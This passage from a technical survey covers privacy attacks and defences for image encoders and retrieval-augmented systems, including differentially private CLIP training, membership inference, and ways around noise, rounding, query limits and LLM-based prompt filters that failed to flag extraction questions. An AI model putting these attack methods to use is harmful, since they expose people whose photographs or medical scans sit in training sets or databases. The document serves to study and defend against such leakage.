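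Real attacks may succeed much less often than the limit allows. Sander and colleagues cite earlier work in which models with $\varepsilon$ as high as 100 withstood known attacks. This is useful evidence about those attacks, but the mathematical guarantee provides very little protection at that level.

### Clipping and noise

The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. In each step, the program draws a random batch and computes a separate gradient for each item's loss $\ell_i$. If a gradient is longer than a limit $C$, the program shortens it to length $C$, which is called clipping. It then adds up the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise:

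$$\tilde g=\sum_{i}\operatorname{clip}_C(\nabla\ell_i)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)$$

Adding or removing one item changes the sum by at most $C$, and the noise hides a change of that size. An accounting method then combines the privacy lost in all the steps into a final $\varepsilon$, which increases with the number of steps and decreases with the amount of noise.

The argument requires each item to affect only its own gradient. CLIP breaks this rule, because a pair's caption also appears in the loss of every other image in the batch. Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Contrastive Learning via Bounding Group-level Contribution*, explain the consequence. When a new pair joins a batch of $B$ pairs, all $B$ existing gradients can change. Each has length at most $C$ after clipping, so it can move by up to $2C$, from one direction to the opposite one. The new pair adds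 a gradient of length up to $C$. The whole sum can therefore change by

$$2BC+C=(2B+1)\,C$$

In a batch of 8,192 pairs, the largest change that the noise must hide is more than 16,000 times the limit for an ordinary loss, and the noise has to grow in proportion. Larger batches do not solve the problem, because the clipped gradients can add up to at most $BC$, about half of that change, whatever the batch size.

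Ko and colleagues replaced the batch normalisation layers in a ResNet-50 because these layers mix information between the items in a batch, which DP-SGD does not allow. The training loss then failed to converge on 600,000 pairs, even without clipping or noise. With clipping and noise turned on, the loss stopped being a valid number after the third pass.

### DP-CLIP

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarding Data in Multimodal AI*, proposed DP-CLIP, which computes one gradient for the whole batch, clips it to length $C$ and adds noise. One image-text pair can change the clipped gradient by at most $2C$, however many other pairs it affects.

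Huang and colleagues started with OpenAI's trained CLIP and fine-tuned it on labelled pictures, using the class names to write the captions. The accuracies were:

| Dataset | Before fine-tuning | ε = 0.25 | ε = 1 | ε = 10 | No privacy protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 48.1% | 97.7% | 98.4% | 98.7% | 99.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 66.3% | 88.8% | 90.4% | 91.4% | 92.1% |
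| CIFAR-10 | 88.3% | 93.2% | 94.7% | 95.5% | 95.1% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 24.9% | 87.2% | 90.3% | 92.5% | 93.8% |

DP-CLIP's privacy protection appears to reduce accuracy very little, by at most 3.5 points at $\varepsilon=1$. But the guarantee covers only the pictures used for fine-tuning, not the 400 million pairs in OpenAI's original training data. The accuracy figures are also for telling ten classes apart, which is much easier than finding one particular image.

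The published values of $\varepsilon$ may also be too low. Huang and colleagues followed earlier work in not counting the privacy lost in the runs they used to tune the learning rate, clipping limit $C$ and batch size. They also scaled the noise to $C$, although one pair can change the clipped gradient by $2C$. If their accounting assumed a change of only $C$, the true $\varepsilon$ is higher than stated.

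### Smaller groups for contrastive training

Another weakness of DP-CLIP is that it clips the whole batch's gradient to length $C$, so a batch of 8,192 pairs can contribute no more signal than a batch of 16. Li, Gong and colleagues propose DP-GCL, which splits each batch at random into groups. Its loss compares each pair only with others in its group, and it clips each group's gradient separately before adding the gradients up. One pair affects only its own group's gradient, so it still changes the sum by at most $2C$, but with $K$ groups the sum can reach length $KC$.

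| Method | What the loss compares each pair with | Largest possible signal | Largest change from one pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping each pair's gradient | All 8,192 pairs | 8,192*C* | 16,385*C* |
| DP-CLIP | All 8,192 pairs | *C* | 2*C* |
| DP-GCL, 512 groups | About 16 pairs | 512*C* | 2*C* |

The actual signal is smaller than the maximum because the gradients point in different directions. The drawback is that each pair has far fewer wrong captions to learn from. Larger groups generally gave better results without privacy noise, but with noise the best size was about 4 to 16 pairs. Both changes are necessary. If the loss still compares each pair with the whole batch, one pair can affect every group, and the required noise grows with the number of groups.

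Li, Gong and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP on four sets of captioned images and measured how often a text search returned the right image among the first ten results:

| Dataset | Before fine-tuning | DP-CLIP, ε = 1 | DP-GCL, ε = 1 | DP-CLIP, ε = 10 | DP-GCL, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDES (pedestrians) | 10.7% | 11.7% | 40.0% | 13.3% | 48.1% |
| RSTPReid (pedestrians) | 11.7% | 11.8% | 21.4% | 14.4% | 34.5% |
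| Fashion | 2.4% | 2.4% | 9.5% | 3.0% | 24.7% |
| ROCO (radiology) | 20.2% | 18.0% | 25.3% | 20.5% | 38.4% |

On this harder task, DP-CLIP hardly improved on the original model. DP-GCL improved on it in every case but was still far less accurate than ordinary training. When retrieving captions for PEDES images, DP-GCL's accuracy was 55.8% at $\varepsilon=1$ and 65.9% at $\varepsilon=10$, compared with 87.9% without protection.

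Li, Gong and colleagues also ran a membership attack, which identified 65.2% of RSTPReid's members at a 1% false-positive rate without differential privacy and none with it. With differential privacy, the rate fell from 40.8% to 1.4% on Fashion and from 10.4% to 2.6% on PEDES. Fine-tuning on a few tens of thousands of images can thus expose a large share of them, and differentially private training prevented most of this exposure. A stronger attack might still identify more members, up to the limit that $\varepsilon$ sets.

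DP-GCL does not yet replace CLIP's original training. Li, Gong and colleagues lacked the computing power to train at that scale. They did train small image-only encoders on CIFAR-10 from random weights. At $\varepsilon=10$, a simple classifier using the embeddings was right 42.3% of the time, compared with 30.6% using embeddings from an untrained network.

### Training on captions instead

Sander and colleagues avoid the contrastive loss. Their model, DP-Cap, has an image encoder and a decoder that predicts the caption one token at a time. The loss for each image-caption pair depends only on that pair, so ordinary DP-SGD works.

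They first trained the model on computer-generated textures, which contain no private information, and then on the 233 million LAION pairs. Each step used a batch of about 1.3 million pairs. Such a large batch makes the noise small relative to the sum of the gradients, and DP-Cap's training tolerated it well. The results on ImageNet were:

| Training pairs | ε | Zero-shot accuracy | Accuracy of a classifier trained on 10 images per class |
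|---|---|---|---|
| 233 million | No protection | 25.2% | 57.9% |
| 233 million | 8 | 7.8% | 31.8% |
| 233 million | 2 | 3.2% | 23.9% |
| 233 million | 1 | 1.1% | 19.9% |
| 23 million | 8 | 0.7% | 13.3% |
| 2.3 million | 8 | 0.1% | 8.1% |

Zero-shot accuracy understates how useful DP-Cap's embeddings are. A simple classifier trained on them with ImageNet's full training set reached 63.4% accuracy at $\varepsilon=8$, compared with 77.5% without protection. But zero-shot accuracy is closer to what text-to-image search needs, and at $\varepsilon=1$, where the privacy guarantee is strong, it was only about 1%, compared with 0.1% by chance. DP-Cap is also awkward for search because it has no text encoder whose output could be compared with stored image embeddings. A search system would have to run the decoder on every candidate image for each query.

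The last two rows point to a problem for smaller developers. Models trained on small datasets leaked the most in Gomez's experiments, so they most need protection. But with 2.3 million pairs, DP-Cap's zero-shot accuracy was at chance even at $\varepsilon=8$. Training from scratch with differential privacy therefore works best on very large datasets, where the average item needs it least. It can still be worthwhile there because it protects the few items that the model would otherwise memorise strongly. A company with a small private collection will usually do better starting from a public model and applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning.

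### One image or one person

The guarantees of DP-CLIP, DP-GCL and DP-Cap each cover a single image–caption pair. Someone with many photographs in the training set gets much less protection. To compare training with and without all $k$ of a person's photographs, one can remove them one at a time and apply the definition at each step. This gives

$$\text{TPR}\le e^{k\varepsilon}\cdot\text{FPR}+\delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

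With $\varepsilon=1$ per photograph and a negligible $\delta$, an attack with a 1% false-positive rate has a true-positive rate of at most 2.7% against a person with one photograph in the training set, 7.4% with two, 20% with three and 55% with four. With five or more, this limit is practically useless. People in WebFace4M have about 19 photographs each, so protecting a typical person there at $\varepsilon=1$ would require $\varepsilon$ of about 0.05 per photograph. The same calculation applies to copies of one picture on different websites, which is a good reason to remove duplicates before private training.

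The alternative is user-level differential privacy, which treats everything from one person as a single item and limits its combined effect. Li, Gong and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Xu and others that does this for image embeddings. It trains the encoder as a classifier and needs labelled data. Developers of face models often have identity labels already. For photographs from the web, a developer would first have to work out which ones show the same person, and that could mean running face recognition on the whole collection. Group photographs are harder still, because the training program would have to count each one against everyone in it.

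## Defences applied to queries, outputs and databases

A company that uses a third-party encoder can control what users submit, what the service returns and which records it searches, although it cannot remove what the encoder memorised. These controls can hide traces of the training set, the contents of the searched database, or both.

### Returning less information

A service that returns ranked results instead of embeddings blocks attacks that use the vectors directly, such as EncoderMI and PartCrop. This helps only if the encoder is private, because an attacker can download a public CLIP model and run the attack without the service.

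An attacker can also use ranks when the system doesn't return distances. For example, if a face search lets customers build their own collections, an attacker could upload several photographs of a woman and 1,000 photographs of people who look like her, then search with another photograph of her. If few of the look-alikes rank above her own photographs, the encoder places her photographs close together, which is some evidence that it was trained on photographs of her.

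A service that returns similarity scores can round them to hide small differences between single scores, but averaging several scores often recovers those differences. In the invented example from the discussion of face models, person A's three photographs had pairwise similarities of 0.78, 0.72 and 0.69, and person B's had 0.74, 0.55 and 0.51. Rounding to one decimal place gives 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7 for A, and 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 for B, but the averages are still 0.73 and 0.60. The rounding errors cancel because the scores are spread over several rounding steps. If the scores all round to the same value, the attacker can alter the photographs slightly to spread the scores out.

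A face lock that returns only "match" or "no match" rounds its similarity score as coarsely as possible. An attacker can still roughly estimate the original photograph's score by blurring the photograph step by step and noting when the result changes.

### Adding noise

If a service adds independent noise with standard deviation $s$ to every answer, an attacker can repeat the same query $k$ times and average the answers. The noise in the average has standard deviation

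$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{k}}$$

If a system adds fresh noise to every answer, an attacker can repeat a query and average the answers, which reduces the noise by the square root of the number of queries. Noise of 0.2 on a similarity score falls to 0.02 after 100 queries. In Ko and colleagues' tests on CLIP, noise of 0.5 in each entry of the embedding stopped the attacks, while noise of 0.01 barely affected them. An attacker could reduce fresh noise from 0.5 to 0.01 by averaging 2,500 answers.

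Ordinary users search once, so they don't average out the noise added to similarity scores. If the right caption has a similarity of 0.3 with an image and a wrong one has 0.2, independent noise of 0.2 on each score ranks the wrong caption first more than a third of the time.

The service can instead compute the noise from the image and a secret key, so the same image always gets the same noise. Averaging $k$ identical queries then leaves the noise at $s$, however large $k$ is. But if the service derives the noise from the exact file, changing one pixel produces new noise, and the attacker can average over nearly identical copies. Deriving the noise from a coarse version of the embedding would give most of these copies the same noise.

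Different photographs of one person would still get different noise. The attack in *FaceLeaks* pools the scores for 1,225 pairs of photographs, and averaging them would reduce noise that is fixed but independent for each pair by a factor of 35.

Differential privacy can limit the total leakage over many queries, but it does not suit a search that returns stored images. If a photograph is not in the database, the service returns it with probability zero. Applied to the database, the definition then requires

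$$\Pr[\text{return the photograph}\mid\text{it is stored}]\le e^{\varepsilon}\cdot 0+\delta=\delta$$

Since $\delta$ is tiny, a search engine that met this condition would almost never return its own pictures. RAG systems are less constrained, because an answer can draw on several items without reproducing any of them. For text, *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* (Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot, 2026) adapted a defence called ensemble prompting and found that it substantially reduced the leakage from one of the paper's two attacks. Ensemble methods generally combine answers based on different examples, so each example has less influence.

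Zhang and colleagues did not test differential privacy or output perturbation against the ImageAuditor attack. However, their results suggest that a generator leaks less when it copies its reference images less closely. With Conceptrol, which produces more inventive pictures, the attack found about 30% of database members at a 5% false-positive rate, compared with 49% to 65% in the main test. An operator can also turn down the influence of the retrieved image, though this reduces the benefit of retrieval. In the main set-up, where the default setting was 0.6, the attack's AUC stayed above 0.80 at every setting of 0.5 or higher.

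### FACE-AUDITOR under defence

Chen and colleagues tested how well FACE-AUDITOR, which needs only similarity scores, detects training membership against defences. They altered the training images with Fawkes, a free tool that makes almost invisible changes to photographs so that face models embed them in the wrong place. On a dataset of 200 people, the attack's performance fell by less than 6% at all three strengths of the tool.

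This test favoured the auditor because Chen and colleagues applied Fawkes to the whole dataset before training either the target or the shadow model. Both models therefore learned from photographs with the same kind of alteration. An auditor with a shadow model trained on ordinary photographs might do worse.

The audit's performance reportedly dropped only slightly under differentially private training, noise in the scores, and changes to the scores designed to evade it. For private training, this result need not contradict the mathematical guarantee. In three of the four datasets, each member contributed 50 photographs to the training set, so a guarantee that covers one photograph at a time would hardly protect them.

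### Limiting repeated queries

A limit on near-identical queries slows averaging and obstructs attacks that need several versions of one image, such as EncoderMI, which uses ten altered copies. The operator can enforce the limit by comparing each query's embedding with those of the user's recent queries and blocking the user after a few close matches.

Attackers can spread their queries over many accounts or several weeks to avoid the limit. Honest users may trigger it, for example when a warehouse worker photographs the same dress three times to get a better match. The operator of a face service also has to keep embeddings of the faces that people search for, and this log is itself sensitive.

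Limiting repeated queries might not stop MrM, which repeats each question until the system names the hidden object. Yang and colleagues did not test such a limit, but their model of the attack gives an idea of the effect. Suppose the operator allows one try per masked picture, and the attacker hides two objects. If the system names a hidden object 80% of the time when the photograph is in the database and 20% of the time when it is not, it names both objects for 64% of members and 4% of non-members. The attacker could require two right answers and still find most members.

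Query limits are even less useful against attacks that need only one to four queries per image, such as ImageAuditor and Al-Lawati and Wang's direct question. They are more useful against an attacker who tests thousands of candidate images or, like Jica and colleagues, tries to copy images out of the database.

### Detecting and refusing attack queries

The easiest defence is to instruct the generator not to reveal what the database contains. Yang and colleagues found that this made direct questions about membership much less effective, but did little against attacks that hide part of a picture and ask what is missing, which look like ordinary questions about an image.

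Instructing their systems to refuse did not work, so Al-Lawati and Wang tried a separate language model that reads each prompt first and blocks it if it seems intended to extract the retrieved data. They tested three general models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2) and two built for safety screening (Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 4). All five classified the membership question as safe. GPT-5.2 and Llama Guard 4 flagged a request to copy out the stored caption as unsafe, GPT-5.1 called it suspicious, and the other two let it through. A newer model might also recognise the membership question, but the attacker can reword it. Ordinary users, such as a shopper with a photograph of a lamp, might also reasonably ask whether any of the pictures are the same.

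An operator who can inspect the generator's internal values has another option. Zhang and colleagues tested a detector for systems that generate pictures with SDXL and IP-Adapter, an add-on that lets the generator use a reference image. In each of $L$ layers, the generator gives some attention to the user's text and some to the retrieved image. If $a_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ are the total sizes of the text and image attention scores in layer $\ell$, the detector computes

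$$A=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{a_\ell}{b_\ell}$$

A low value means the retrieved image dominates the result. This happens when an attacker leaves the prompt empty or writes "Please describe the retrieved images", which has little effect on an image generator. Both prompts gave abnormally low values early in generation, so the detector could easily distinguish them from ordinary requests.

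ImageAuditor's queries gave normal values because they contain a detailed caption that the generator uses. Including the caption does not weaken the attack, since the generated pictures had an average similarity to the retrieved image of 0.833 with the caption and 0.815 with an empty prompt.

A filter for meaningless text might work better, since the eight tokens that ImageAuditor adds to the caption need not make sense. Removing them would leave only the caption, which retrieves far fewer members. The attacker could respond by limiting the search to combinations of ordinary words, but it is unknown how many members these would retrieve.

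### Changing the stored images or what the generator receives

Altering the stored images makes them harder to match with the attacker's copy, but MrM still worked well when Yang and colleagues flipped, cropped or blurred the images in the database, or converted them to greyscale. However, their attacker applied the same operations to the tested photograph and tried each altered version. An attacker who did not guess the operation might do worse.

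Rotation was the most effective alteration against Al-Lawati and Wang's direct question, but an attacker can get around it by querying all eight versions of a picture under quarter turns and mirror images. If the attacker treats any "yes" as a positive result, the false-positive rate can rise up to eightfold. For Qwen2.5-VL on web pictures, it would rise from 0.1% to at most 0.8%, which is still low.

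Another option is to put the user's picture before the retrieved ones, which weakened the direct-question attack. Al-Lawati and Wang attribute this to positional bias, the tendency of vision-language models to treat images differently depending on their position. Changing the order requires no extra setup, but the protection depends on a weakness that later models may not have. An operator would also need to check that the new order does not make ordinary answers worse.

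Giving the generator fewer images protects captions more than membership. When Al-Lawati and Wang raised the number of radiology images from 5 to 20, the share of tested scans for which Qwen2.5-VL returned the exact stored caption rose from 45% to 70%, but with InternVL3.5 it fell from 41% to 34%. The membership attack's success hardly changed, because the reranker compares images with images and nearly always keeps the matching one.

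A more drastic defence is to withhold the retrieved item. For text systems, *DCMI* (2025) proposes converting each retrieved document into short statements of how the people and things in it are related, and giving the generator only those statements. An image system could pass on a caption instead of the picture. The generator would then have no second picture to compare when asked Al-Lawati and Wang's question, but MrM could still succeed if the caption mentions the hidden horse. The generator would also lose the visual detail that is often the reason for retrieving images.

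### Restricting who can search which records

Access control can completely prevent users without permission from inferring whether a scan is in the database. If a user's searches never reach the scan, even the best attack on its database membership does no better than chance, an AUC of 0.5. Access control does not protect the training set, because every user's queries go through the same encoder.

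The system must apply access restrictions before it searches. Suppose a hospital's system fetches the 20 nearest scans from all departments, then removes those the doctor may not see. If only 19 results appear, the doctor can infer that another department has a close match. Someone with broad permissions or a colleague's password can still run any of the attacks. Access restrictions are of little use in a public image search, which is meant to let strangers search everything.

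The papers on MrM, ImageAuditor and the attack by Al-Lawati and Wang report no tests of access control or query limits. The case for access control rests mostly on reasoning rather than experiments, but it is stronger than the case for filters, which have to recognise a harmful question from its wording.

### Are binary codes and stored indices safer?

Some systems store a short string of bits for each image instead of a full embedding. In deep hashing, a network learns to give similar images similar strings, and the search compares images by counting the bits that differ. The strings are unreadable, but they still carry information about the distance between images.

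In a simple kind of hash, each bit records which side of a random plane the embedding lies on, so two embeddings at an angle $\theta$ (in degrees) differ on average in a fraction $\theta/180$ of their bits. With 64 bits, two photographs with a cosine similarity of 0.73 differ in about 15 bits, and two with a similarity of 0.60 in about 19. The difference for one pair is too noisy to separate members of the training set from non-members, but an attacker with many photographs of a person can average the differences over many pairs.

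Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Inversion Attack Against Deep Hashing*, generated images from a hashing model that returns only codes. Their attacker sends the model public images of the same general kind as the training data, such as faces of other people, then groups the resulting codes into clusters and works out a typical code for each. The attacker then steers an image generator, trained on the public images, towards pictures whose codes are close to the typical one.

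Zhao and colleagues report detailed reconstructions without access to the code of any training image. Reconstruction produces a picture that the attacker did not have, whereas membership inference tests one that the attacker already has. A reconstructed face does not establish whether anyone was in the training set, because it represents a cluster of codes and need not copy any photograph. The attacker also found the clusters using other people's pictures, so a convincing face may belong to nobody in the training set.

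Stored indices can reveal much more. Some systems for searching scanned documents keep about a thousand vectors per page, one for each small square of the image. In *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices*, Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026) tested what someone who runs or breaks into such an index could recover. They trained an image generator on about 683,000 public pages and their vectors, then gave it only the vectors of pages from a separate collection. The generated pages contained 47% of the original words, and 45% of the numbers, capitalised words and acronyms. When they used the generated pages as search queries, the original page ranked first among 19,252 pages 98.4% of the time.

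They also tested two protections that need little computation. Pooling merges groups of vectors, and shuffling stores a page's vectors in random order. Shuffling does not affect the search, because this kind of retriever matches each part of the query with its best vector regardless of storage order. Either protection cut the share of recovered words to about 8%. However, each vector still contained information about its position on the page, which a second network used to restore the order of shuffled vectors. The share of pages that ranked first then rose from 3.8% to 93.5%. Inverting pooled vectors remains an open problem.

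The attack was weaker on another retriever, where the original page came first 70.2% of the time and the generated pages contained fewer words than a simple baseline recovered. Most photograph indices hold one vector per image, which gives an attacker less to reconstruct from than a thousand vectors would. But Liu and colleagues are right to recommend protecting an index like the documents themselves. Membership inference is even simpler than reconstruction, because someone with a stolen index and the same encoder can embed a portrait and look for a matching vector without generating anything.

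A matching hash code is weaker evidence of membership than a matching embedding, because hashing is designed to group similar images together. Two pictures of the same dog may well share a code. If codes were instead spread evenly over all 64-bit strings, an accidental match among 259,057 images would be practically impossible.

### When privacy protection prevents an audit

Al-Lawati and Wang describe two people who might use their attack. One has a patient's scan and wants to learn whose it is or what the diagnosis was. The other is an artist who wants to know whether a database contains a drawing that was added without permission. Both submit a picture and ask whether the system has a copy, so a filter that blocks the query about the scan also blocks the artist's.

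Chen and colleagues see the same conflict in face recognition. They want individuals and regulators to use FACE-AUDITOR to find misuse, and developers to use it on their own models. They also warn that an intruder could use it on a model that diagnoses disease from faces, and suggest that criminal law, such as Britain's Data Protection Act 2018, could deter this. Unlike noise and query limits, a law can treat intruders and auditors differently according to their purpose.

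A company that used pictures without permission could add noise or block repeated queries in the name of privacy until outside audits fail. Differentially private training has a similar effect even when the developer means well, because it limits what any test can find, whether a regulator or an intruder runs it. The model may leak almost nothing about a photograph that the developer had no right to use.

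The operator of a searchable database can serve both aims by giving auditors separate access. Once someone has proved that they own a picture, an independent auditor could search the full index for it, without added noise, and report only whether the index contains a copy. The auditor would need some assurance that the service actually uses this index and that nobody removed the picture shortly before the search.

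A training set is harder to audit this way because the developer may no longer have it. If differential privacy has also removed the evidence from the model, an inspector has to rely on download logs, surviving copies of the data and the developer's staff.
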